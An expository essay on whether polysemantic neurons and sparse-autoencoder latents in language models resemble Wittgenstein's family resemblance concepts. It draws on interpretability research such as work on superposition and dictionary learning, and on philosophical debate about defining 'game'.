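# Family Resemblance Concepts and Polysemantic Neural Network Features

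## What it means for a feature to look disjunctive

The members of a family resemblance concept resemble each other in overlapping ways but share no single defining trait. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Some parts of artificial neural networks look a little like this, because they may respond strongly to several kinds of input that have no trait in common, as far as a human reader can tell. Researchers call such a part polysemantic and usually treat it as a mixture of separate concepts that better tools would separate. But if ordinary human concepts can also lack a common trait, then the lack of one doesn't show that the part mixes separate concepts. Work in philosophy, psychology and machine learning bears on whether the comparison holds, though most of it had some other purpose.

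The machine-learning side of the question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layer by layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In some layers, each number passes separately through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one position in such a list, and saying that it "fires" on a token just means that its number is large there.

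One can also study several neurons at once by multiplying each neuron's activation by a weight and adding up the results. The total measures how far the activations point in a certain direction. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of one on itself and zero on everything else. "Feature" means any neuron or direction whose activity someone tries to interpret. Many papers also use it for the property of the input that the direction tracks, but "concept" is safer for that.

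A feature looks disjunctive when the easiest way to describe what it responds to is with a list joined by "or". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. One image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

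### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can give each concept one of these directions, with a little interference because activity along one direction also registers as faint activity along others.

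Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five concepts into two dimensions and varied how often each concept occurred in the data. When all five were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

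Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is fully active, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31. A readout along either of the two far corners gives about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. A threshold can filter out the remaining interference of 0.31, and if the concepts are rare, interference from two of them seldom adds up. If a neuron happens to lie along the first of the five directions, it responds fully to the first concept and at about a third of full strength to each of the two neighbours. Someone who inspected only that neuron would find it polysemantic, although the network has a separate direction for each concept.

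On this account, a disjunctive neuron is a by-product of how the network stores its concepts, which lie along other directions that nobody has examined yet.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, complains that researchers and grantmakers often conflate the two. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. But neurons can also respond to several concepts for other reasons.

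The simplest of these is rotation. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent two concepts, "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a dog". It stores French as equal positive activity in both neurons, and dogs as positive activity in the first and equal negative activity in the second. The two directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, and there are as many dimensions as concepts. Yet the first neuron fires on both French and dogs. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons.

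Bricken and colleagues give a stranger case, in which polysemanticity lowers the loss even when the network has no other neurons to represent the concepts. Their network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A *or* B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the disjunctive neuron. Bricken and colleagues use the example to explain why they gave up on building networks whose neurons each represent a single concept. The example also implies, though they do not say so, that this neuron does not combine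 concepts the network represents separately, because the network has no direction for A alone and distinguishes only "A or B" from "C or D".

Chan adds a case where a neuron may look polysemantic because of the observer's choice of concepts. A small network can multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, by using their sum and their difference. Someone who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when *x* is large or *y* is large, and may well call it polysemantic. Chan notes that one could equally say that *x* + *y* was the natural quantity and the observer had the wrong list of concepts. He also mentions concepts that share a neuron because they tend to occur together, networks that store information nonlinearly, and networks that memorise answers without anything worth calling a concept.

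Chan makes only modest claims for these alternatives. He has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of what people observe. He also doubts that correlation can explain the more blatant cases in language models, where the contexts are almost certainly unrelated. Superposition therefore remains the best first guess about a neuron like the one for citations and Korean, but a disjunctive appearance doesn't confirm that guess for any particular neuron.

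### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the hidden directions. Dictionary learning attempts this by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Write **x** for the activations at one token. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes how active each entry of the dictionary is, and the decoder rebuilds **x** from those values:

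$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each entry *i* is a latent. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activity, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction (of length one), $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, and the two **b** terms are learned offsets. Training balances two conflicting aims. It penalizes the squared error so that the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones, and it penalizes the sum of the latents' activities (an L1 penalty) so that few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied the 4,096-latent dictionary in detail. They judged the latents considerably more monosemantic than the neurons.

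A latent survives training if it helps the sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruct activations using few active latents, whether or not a person could name what it represents. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether networks are composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, though the recurrence of similar latents across different models inclines them towards the first view. There is some reason for caution, because Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent may therefore look disjunctive because of the network, the SAE, or the person interpreting the contexts in which it activates.

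### How a feature gets its label

To interpret a feature, a researcher runs the network on a large body of text and records the inputs on which the feature is active, which are called its activating contexts. The researcher then collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and a person or a language model labels the feature by describing what those passages share.

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and published the labels with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to EleutherAI, an open research group that later built a much cheaper pipeline for SAE latents, the labelling model receives a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by the neuron's activation on it. Most of the labels were poor. By Chan's count, only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total, got a short explanation that captured more than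 half of the variance in their activity.

OpenAI suggested that a short label might fail because the neuron represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. We can't tell which from the label alone. Someone writing in a language without the word "sibling" would have to describe a unified concept as "brother or sister", and that description would look just as disjunctive as the one for citations and Korean. Splitting the concept in two would be a mistake, because the language only needs a new word.

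The routine is also biased, because asking what the passages share presupposes that they share something. A labeller who can't find a common trait has to settle for a vague one, list the cases, or ignore the passages that don't fit. And because the routine uses only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the labeller may never see a second group of contexts that activates it slightly less. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses part of this problem with guidelines for writing interpretations that hold over a broader set of activating contexts.

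### A neuron for cooking and erotica

A neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, shows how hard the judgement can be. In *shiva's right foot's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum author shiva's right foot describes finding neuron 3024 in the model's 24th layer while browsing OpenAI's online neuron viewer. It fires on cooking instructions such as "whip the double cream, vanilla seeds and icing sugar together", and also on passages from erotic stories, including one in which a man wipes semen off himself or someone else. The passages that activate it most strongly are mostly recipes, and the erotic ones appear only after a click on "show more". A labeller who saw only the first screen would have written "cooking". This is one person's informal reading of a handful of passages, so it is an illustration rather than a finding.

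There is some evidence that neuron 3024 mixes two concepts, recipes and erotica, but it is weaker than it looks. In the same layer, shiva's right foot found neuron 4120, which is more fully about erotic stories and even shares a top passage with 3024, so the network seems able to pick out erotica without the recipes. But people have a concept of erotica and also a broader concept of pleasure, and nobody infers from the first that the second is really two concepts mixed together.

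The author leans towards this broader reading and suggests that food and sex both fall under "a generalized hedonistic concept". If that is right, the neuron should also respond to other pleasures, such as hot baths and massages, but the post reports no such test. "Pleasure" may also be too broad a label. It covers many things that are neither food nor sex, and an observer determined to find a theme can nearly always find one that general.

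Another possible link is the word "cream", which the author takes to be the main one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) shows that such links are common. Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in nine language models, using 407 words with more than one meaning. They found that two sentences with the same word in different senses ("bank" for money, "bank" of a river) activate more similar sets of neurons than two sentences with different words for the same thing. SAEs do not remove the effect, since between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words failed to separate the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa did not examine neuron 3024, but on their account it could be a detector for a word form, with a single trigger that occurs in both recipes and erotic writing. The quoted passages only partly support this reading, because "cream" occurs in the recipe but not in the erotic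 sentence. Both sentences do describe somebody handling a thick, pale substance, which is a narrower theme than pleasure but broader than a single word.

The same few passages therefore support "cooking or erotica", "pleasure", "cream" and "thick pale substances", and closer reading won't settle which is right. Perhaps none of these covers every case, and the recipes resemble some of the erotic passages in wording, others in texture and others in mood. A human concept with that structure would be a family resemblance concept, which people use without trouble. A feature like neuron 3024 could therefore be either a failure of decomposition that a better dictionary would fix or a concept of the kind that people also have.

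## Wittgenstein's argument about games and the objections to it

Wittgenstein introduced family resemblance to answer a complaint about his own work. Much of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes what he calls language-games, small imaginary scenes in which people use words to get something done, such as one builder ordering slabs from another. In §65 a critic objects that he has described all sorts of language-games without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that the cases are related in many different ways, with no single thing common to all of them. He illustrates this with a more familiar word, "game".

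### Looking at games

In §66, Wittgenstein asks the reader to consider board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests. He warns against assuming that they must have something in common because we call them all games. The way to find out whether they share a trait is to examine them, so he tells the reader, "don't think, but look!"

He then tests several traits that all games might share. To test whether all games are amusing, he asks the reader to compare chess with noughts and crosses. Patience (solitaire) has only one player, so not all games involve competition between players, and nobody wins or loses when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it again. Skill at chess has little to do with skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other traits. Some similarities disappear and others appear from one kind of game to the next. Wittgenstein concludes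 that games form "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", like the similarities in build, eye colour, gait and temperament among people in one family.

In §67 he compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, and no single fibre has to run through its whole length. People extend the concept of number, for example, when a new kind of number is directly related to some of the older kinds and, through them, indirectly related to the rest.

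Four games are enough to show the structure. Call the traits A, B, C and D:

| Game | A: a ball | B: competition | C: cards | D: one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis (AB) | yes | yes | | |
| Bridge (BC) | | yes | yes | |
| Patience (CD) | | | yes | yes |
| Throwing a ball at a wall (DA) | yes | | | yes |

Each game shares one trait with the next, and the last shares one with the first. But tennis and patience share none of the four traits, and bridge and throwing a ball at a wall also share none, so no trait is common to all the games.

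The argument works by counterexample, so it defeats the traits that Wittgenstein lists. It doesn't prove that nobody could find a better one.

### The "or" in §67

Later in §67 an opponent suggests that the members of such a family share something, "namely the disjunction of all their common properties". In the table, this would be the property of having a ball, competition, cards or a single player. Wittgenstein answers that the opponent is "only playing with words", and that one might as well say the overlapping of the fibres is something that runs through the whole thread.

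He doesn't explain what is wrong with the suggestion, but it has two clear problems. First, the members of any collection share a property of this kind. A teapot, the number nine and Portugal all have the property of being a teapot, the number nine or Portugal. If this counted as having something in common, the claim that games have something in common would be trivial. Second, the disjunction doesn't help us decide whether a new case is a game. Someone who packs tennis balls into boxes at a factory is doing something with a ball but isn't playing a game.

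The exchange applies to features with labels of the form "A or B or C". Bricken and colleagues' neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text has an accurate label of this kind. By Wittgenstein's reasoning, the label is no evidence that the neuron represents one concept. But it isn't evidence for four concepts either, because games also satisfy a disjunction and "game" seems to be one concept. If the two cases differ, the difference is whether the members have overlapping similarities, and citations and Korean text don't seem to.

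The table also shows a problem that Wittgenstein doesn't discuss. Two shorter descriptions, "ball games or card games" and "competitive games or games for one", each fit all four games. Suppose a feature fired on exactly these four. A labeller who chose the first description would want to split the feature by equipment, grouping tennis with throwing a ball at a wall, while one who chose the second would group tennis with bridge. Both labels are accurate, so we can't use accuracy to decide where the feature divides, or whether it divides at all.

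In §68 the opponent proposes that "number" is the logical sum of several narrower concepts (cardinal numbers, rational numbers, real numbers and so on) and that "game" is a sum of the same kind. This is close to what interpretability researchers mean when they call a feature a mixture. Wittgenstein replies "It need not be so", which is weaker than saying that it is never so. He grants that people could use "number" for a closed list, but says they don't use "game" that way.

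A few pages before his discussion of games, Wittgenstein discusses a broom. It consists of a broomstick and a brush, but that doesn't mean someone who says "Bring me the broom" is really asking for a stick and a brush. Similarly, if a sparse autoencoder split a feature into parts, this would not by itself show that the network had been using the parts separately.

### Blurred boundaries

The rest of the passage is about the boundaries of concepts. Wittgenstein says that nobody has drawn a boundary around games, and that this has never troubled anyone who used the word. To explain it, we would describe some games and add that these and similar things are called "games" (§69), and we don't know any more than that ourselves. We can draw a boundary for a special purpose, but the concept was usable before we did, just as "one pace" was a usable measure before someone fixed it at 75 cm. In §71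 he responds to the logician Gottlob Frege, who compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that it makes sense to tell someone in a city square to "stand roughly there", even though this sets no exact boundary.

On Wittgenstein's account, games have no common trait and the concept "game" has no sharp boundary, but these are separate claims. A list of only the four games in the table has a sharp boundary even if those games share no trait. "Tall" has a blurred boundary, although everything tall is tall in the same respect, its height.

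Only the first of these carries over easily to neural networks. Speakers may not have decided whether a new pastime is a game, but a network's weights determine exactly how active a feature is on any input. That activity comes in degrees, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a threshold, which is a bit like fixing the pace at 75 cm.

### Bambrough's defence

The philosopher Renford Bambrough made larger claims for the argument than Wittgenstein had. In a 1960 paper, he credited Wittgenstein with solving the problem of universals. *Family resemblance and the problem of universals* (Hommen, 2025) describes this problem as the question of when different things fall under the same general term. Realists answer that the things share a feature, while nominalists answer that people merely agree to group them together, which makes the grouping look arbitrary. Bambrough thought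 that both sides wrongly assumed that only a shared feature could justify the use of one word. If overlapping similarities can justify it too, the realist is right that calling chess a game is not arbitrary, and the nominalist is right that games have no common element.

His formal example has five objects and five traits, with each object lacking a different trait:

ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE

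No trait occurs in all five objects, but any two share three. Bambrough also imagined ten members of the Churchill family and ten features of the family face, such as bushy eyebrows and a cleft chin. Each person would lack a different feature, so no feature would be common to all ten people, yet everyone would recognise the face.

These families are much tighter than the one in the table. Neither Bambrough nor Hommen discusses neurons, but this difference makes some family resemblance concepts easier for a network to represent than others. Each of Bambrough's five objects has at least four of the five traits. A single neuron can test for this by adding up five inputs, each 0 or 1, and firing when the total exceeds 3.5. It would then respond to a family with no common trait, without storing five concepts separately. The looser pattern of AB, BC, CD and DA is harder. A neuron that compares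 a weighted sum of the four traits with a threshold cannot accept those four combinations and reject both AC and BD. The two groups have the same average (half of each trait), so if all four members scored above the threshold, AC and BD could not both score below it.

Bambrough went too far when he applied the family resemblance model to every general term. Hommen points out that "brother" may well continue to apply only to male siblings, whatever new cases turn up. He also quotes Wittgenstein calling the concept of cardinal number "rigorously circumscribed". So the argument shows at most that some concepts lack a common trait, and whether a particular concept lacks one has to be settled separately.

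### Suits's definition of playing a game

Bernard Suits (2014) says in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, that "game" is not a family resemblance concept. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits's full definition has four parts. First, the player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, which Suits calls the prelusory goal. Second, the player uses only the means that the rules permit. Third, the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer can't carry the ball to the hole. Fourth, the player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his observation that adding needless obstacles seems irrational everywhere except in games, where it is essential.

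The definition fits some of Wittgenstein's cases. In patience, the goal is to get the cards into order, which would be easy if the player could search through the pack. The child with the ball also fits, if the child is trying to catch it every time. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder to fit, because the children sing, go round in a circle and fall down with no obvious obstacle. The definition also includes activities that few people call games. A New Statesman article (2019) defending Suits gives the example of a mountain climber who would refuse a helicopter ride to the top, and concedes that the analysis "does not exactly fit the English word".

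Part of the mismatch may come from translation. Wittgenstein wrote about the German word *Spiel*, which covers both play and games. Suits instead defined the act of *playing* a game, according to the reference entry *game definition*.

*A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position on the definability of ‘game’* (2019) argues that Suits never finds a feature common to all games. It also argues that he misunderstands Wittgenstein, who objected only to the idea that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions as such. This reading of Wittgenstein fits §76, where he says that if someone drew a sharp boundary, the resulting concept would be different from the ordinary one but akin to it, as a picture with clear outlines may be akin to a blurred one. Suits's concept of a game looks like one of these sharper concepts.

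Suits therefore hasn't refuted Wittgenstein about the word "game". Still, his definition covers chess, tennis and patience, which is far more than a reader of §66 would expect. Wittgenstein looked for a trait they share and missed the one Suits found. This should worry anyone who labels features, because a labeller who writes "A or B or C" has usually also looked for a common trait and not found one.

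### Traits that are not on the surface

Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, suggests how someone could miss a trait common to all games. Suppose you see a man shuffle a pack of cards, lay them out in piles and turn them over. You ask what game he is playing, and he says he is telling fortunes. His movements may closely resemble those of patience, but you can't insist that he is playing a game. Similarly, two boys fighting in anger may move just like wrestlers in a gymnasium without playing a game. Apparently, something other than visible resemblance separates games from activities that look like them.

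Mandelbaum uses Wittgenstein's metaphor of a family to argue against him. Three unrelated people with the same round heads and deep-set eyes look alike, but a family resemblance also requires shared ancestry. The members of a family therefore do have something in common, although it isn't a facial feature. The equivalent for games might be a purpose, such as the capacity to hold the interest of players or spectators for no practical reason. This purpose wouldn't appear in a rule book, because people who write rule books assume that readers already know what a game is.

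Mandelbaum accepts the instruction to look and see, but thinks Wittgenstein looked in the wrong place. He doesn't claim that all games share a purpose, or even that they must share something. His criticism is slightly unfair, since Wittgenstein does ask whether all games are amusing, and a game's rules don't mention amusement either. Philosophers have also argued about whether relational traits work any better as definitions. Such definitions became popular in the philosophy of art from the 1960s, and *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'* (2007) opposes them. But a critic of any particular definition can still accept Mandelbaum's main point that a trait may be real without being visible in the members.

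Stephan Körner made a related objection in an Open University broadcast with Bambrough. He said he would find it unilluminating to be told that "to the left of" and "greater than" show a family resemblance, and much more helpful to be told that both are transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z*, it also holds between *x* and *z*. Comparing left-hand things with large things would not reveal this shared trait, because it is part of the relations' logical structure.

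Körner's other example is the integers, which he would explain as one, or any number that results from adding one to it once or repeatedly. This explanation contains an "or", but it is a good one because it gives a rule that generates every positive integer. So an "or" in a label isn't a problem if the alternatives follow from a rule.

The contexts that activate a feature are like the photographs. A trait that unites them might be a relation between the text and what follows it, or the feature's effect on the network's output. Someone who compared only their wording would miss this trait, just as someone who compared only how the cards are handled would confuse patience with fortune-telling.

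### Does everything resemble everything?

If only resemblance holds a concept together, it is hard to see why the concept doesn't expand without limit. Mandelbaum cites Robert Richman, who in 1962 named this "the Problem of Wide-Open Texture". If a concept includes something with features A and B, it can admit something with B and C, then something with C and D, and after enough steps almost anything gets in. Hommen discusses the example of poker and stock trading, which both use real money, yet nobody concludes that stock trading is a game. We can't simply require more similarities, because Wittgenstein's account seems to allow a full member that resembles just one other member in just one respect.

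In *Against Family Resemblance*, McGinn argues that everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so mere similarity can't be the basis of a concept. If someone looks like Winston Churchill, the things that look like that person include certain breeds of dog and even some clouds. McGinn suspects that the word "family" makes this difficulty easy to miss, since real families have a common feature that excludes strangers.

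One answer is that resemblance limits a concept when we also consider what its members *don't* resemble. A post in a PhilPapers forum thread, *Games and Family Resemblances*, states that every member of the family is more like some other member than any member is like a non-member. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn similarly described a child who learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart from examples and corrections, without definitions. This works because the child contrasts each kind with its rivals, and because few birds are halfway between a swan and a goose. If there were a continuous range of birds between them, the child couldn't tell from resemblance alone where to stop using the word "swan".

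But the answer depends on which traits we compare. A person telling her own fortune with cards has no partner, so she matches a patience player on all four traits in the table. No similarity measure that uses only those traits could count patience as a game and exclude fortune-telling. We could add purpose as a trait, but we would need a reason to add it other than already knowing that patience is a game and fortune-telling isn't.

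In *Games and Family Resemblances*, Manser (1967) objects to Bambrough that resemblances cannot explain why games belong together. When we look at a family photograph and notice the Churchill face, the caption has already told us who belongs to the family. We may notice a "family likeness" in one more person and then learn that he is just a friend. Similarly, anyone who lists the characteristics of games must already know which activities are games and which of their characteristics are relevant.

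Bambrough may have seen that overlapping traits were not enough, since he ended up saying that games do have something in common, namely that they are games. The philosopher Nicholas Griffin called this true but "profoundly unhelpful". Hommen tries to defend it. On his reading, Wittgenstein thought that people recognise a basic likeness among games that no list of traits can capture, just as they see that light blue and dark blue are alike without finding a common ingredient. Speakers show that they grasp the likeness by using the word correctly. This does stop the concept from spreading to things like stock trading, which lacks the playful nature that poker has. But it does so by giving games an essence, and Hommen accepts that his reading makes Wittgenstein a radical kind of essentialist, which is a serious drawback in a defence of family resemblance.

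Manser's objection is less serious for features. A theory of the word "game" has to explain why some activities count as games and others don't, but we already know which inputs activate a feature. The activations identify the members of the group, as the caption does for a family photograph. We still have to find out whether those inputs resemble each other more than they resemble the inputs that don't activate the feature.

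McGinn's objection is more serious, because a labeller with a few dozen passages can always find some chain of resemblances among them. The labeller can test a proposed resemblance by checking whether the neuron also responds to other inputs that share it, such as passages about emulsion paint for a neuron that supposedly responds to thick, pale substances.

### Homonymy, polysemy and family resemblance

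A word can cover very different things without being a family resemblance word. "Bank" is a case of homonymy, in which unrelated meanings happen to have the same form. "Mouth" is a case of polysemy, in which one word has several related senses: a person, a river and a bottle each have a mouth, and it is easy to see how one use led to another. A family resemblance word has a single sense that applies to varied things. Chess and tennis are games in the same sense of "game", although they have little in common. (The same word has another sense in which pheasants are game.)

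Linguists have several tests for whether a word has one sense or more. Each has its exceptions.

- **Joining.** If one use of a word has to cover two senses at once, the sentence sounds like a pun. "The town has two banks, one with a cash machine and one with ducks" is a joke. "She knows two games, chess and tennis" is not.
- **Ellipsis.** "Ann went to the bank, and so did Ben" can't normally mean that she went to see a cashier and he went to the river. "Ann played a game, and so did Ben" can be true if she played chess and he played football.
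- **Denial.** When a word has two senses, one can truthfully assert and deny it of the same thing. A cashier's office is a bank and, in the other sense, not a bank. To say that chess is a game and not a game is just a contradiction, unless the speaker has changed the subject.

"Bank" and "game" give opposite results on all three tests. Polysemous words give less consistent results. For example, "The book is heavy but well written" doesn't sound like a pun, even though "heavy" describes the physical object and "well written" describes the text.

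These tests show only how many senses a word has, so linguists use other evidence to distinguish homonymy from polysemy. They ask whether the senses have a common origin, and whether ordinary speakers feel that one is an extension of the other. The answers can conflict. Etymologists ultimately trace both meanings of "bank" to related Germanic words, but few English speakers feel any connection. Translation also gives a hint, since other languages usually have different words for unrelated meanings, as French does with *banque* and *rive*.

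Wittgenstein doesn't keep polysemy and family resemblance strictly apart. In §77 he says that a word like "good" must have "a family of meanings", which sounds more like several related senses than one. Mandelbaum also finds family resemblances among the dictionary senses of "art", which include the art of navigation and art as guile. So overlapping similarities can connect the senses of a word as well as the things that fall under one sense.

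The distinction helps to sort disjunctive features if we treat the feature as the word. The neuron for citations and Korean text looks like homonymy. The kind of feature that Ait Hou and Hwa describe, which fires on "bank" in both senses, may resemble this case, except that its contexts share a spelling. The family resemblance reading applies only when the contexts overlap in content and no single trait, including spelling, is common to all of them. The linguists' tests can't settle which case we have, because they rely on speakers noticing when a sentence sounds like a pun. The nearest equivalent for a network would be to check whether its later layers process the different groups of contexts in the same way.

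## The view that disjunctive features are mixtures still to be separated

On the mixture view, a disjunctive feature joins unrelated concepts, as the word "bank" does, and the network represents those concepts separately along other directions. Most interpretability researchers start from this view, with decent reasons. Some neurons in real networks join concepts that an earlier layer had kept separate, and small models show why training would produce such neurons. SAEs can also mix the concepts again in small models, so a latent that still looks disjunctive is not strong evidence against the view.

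### The cat and car neuron

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is in a network called InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it also responds to cat legs.

Olah and colleagues deny that the neuron responds to some subtle trait shared by cats and cars, such as two bright round things on either side of a nose or a radiator grille. Their evidence is feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image to make the neuron fire more strongly, so everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. For this neuron, the method produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Whiskers and furry legs would not raise the activity of a neuron that detected only paired round things.

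Feature visualization is better evidence than a stack of photographs, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing what the photographs share. But it shows only that the neuron's contexts lack a common visual trait, and Wittgenstein held that games lack a common trait too. The comparison with games still looks weak here, because cat faces and car fronts don't seem to have even overlapping similarities.

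Olah and colleagues found stronger evidence elsewhere in the same network. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had a separate neuron for cars before it mixed them with dogs, we can call the later neurons mixtures without judging whether cars and dogs are alike.

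However, the same network does something similar with dog heads. Over three layers it maintains separate detectors for heads that face left and heads that face right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and count the result as a dog-head detector, not a polysemantic neuron. So separating two things and then joining them can't be enough to make the result a mixture.

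Olah and colleagues' glossary reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to *unrelated* things, but we wanted to find out whether the things are related. Later layers may offer a better way to tell. They say a later layer can still retrieve information about dogs, as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. The network needs to retrieve it because it has to distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog and would do badly if it confused them with cars. It presumably has much less need to recover which way a dog was facing.

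Proponents of this view also have a practical reason to separate mixtures. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that researchers cannot study individually.

### Why unrelated concepts share dimensions

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues suggest why training would put concepts as different as cars and dogs in the same neurons. Sharing neurons causes interference, but this harms the network's performance less when the concepts occur together less often.

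In the simplest case, the network has to store two concepts, A and B, in one dimension, a single number *h*. It can add 1 to *h* when A is present and subtract 1 when B is present, then read A off as ReLU(*h*) and B as ReLU(−*h*). Both readouts are right if only one concept is present, but if both are present, the 1 and −1 cancel and the network detects neither.

Suppose, for illustration, that A and B each occur in 5% of inputs, independently of each other. They occur together in 0.25% of inputs, and sharing a dimension gives a squared error of 2 each time, so the average error is 0.005. If the network instead gave the whole dimension to A and ignored B, it would miss B in 5% of inputs, and the average error would be 0.05, ten times as large.

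The same reasoning works for many concepts. If each is present with probability *p*, two given concepts occur together with probability about *p*², which is negligible compared with *p* when *p* is small. Most of the remaining interference occurs on inputs with one concept present, and a ReLU and a threshold can filter it out, as in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found that the change from ignoring a concept to storing it in a shared dimension was abrupt, like a phase change.

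They also tested how co-occurrence affects the directions concepts are given. When two concepts never occurred together, the network gave them opposite directions, as in the example with *h*. When two concepts always occurred together, it placed them at right angles if there was room, and side by side if not. With even less room, it merged them into their sum, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and discarded the difference. In one experiment with three such pairs in two dimensions, all six concepts kept their own directions when each was present in less than about 5% of inputs. As the concepts became more common, the pairs merged one after another.

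Superposition therefore predicts that a polysemantic neuron will usually respond to things that seldom appear together. Bricken and colleagues found an example in their small language model. Their SAE had a latent for Arabic script, and the neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They point out that languages are almost mutually exclusive, which makes them natural candidates for sharing a neuron.

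The Arabic latent also behaves as a separated concept should on the mixture view. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. So the network has a direction for Arabic that has its own effects and that someone looking only at neurons would have missed. This doesn't quite prove that the neuron is *only* a mixture, because "text that isn't in English" is also a legitimate concept.

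### How an SAE can mix concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that the best possible SAE will often mix concepts even if the network has a direction for each one, because mixing gives better reconstructions for the same number of active latents.

They compare an SAE to a way of sending messages. The sender and the receiver both have the dictionary, so the sender only has to transmit the latents' activities, and the receiver uses these to rebuild the network's activations. The *rate* is the average number of active latents. The *distortion* is the average squared error of the reconstruction. Neither quantity measures whether each latent stands for one concept, so they add a third, polysemanticity:

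$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, *m* is the number of latents, and the $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ are the directions of the true concepts. A latent that points along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. If the concept directions are at right angles, an equal mixture of two contributes ½ and an equal mixture of three contributes ⅔.

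Let $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ be the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve with distortion of at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity of at most $P_0$. By their monotonicity theorem, lowering $P_0$ never lowers $R^*$. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't be better than the best of the larger set that contains it. For the same reason, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can't reduce the lowest achievable distortion at a given rate.

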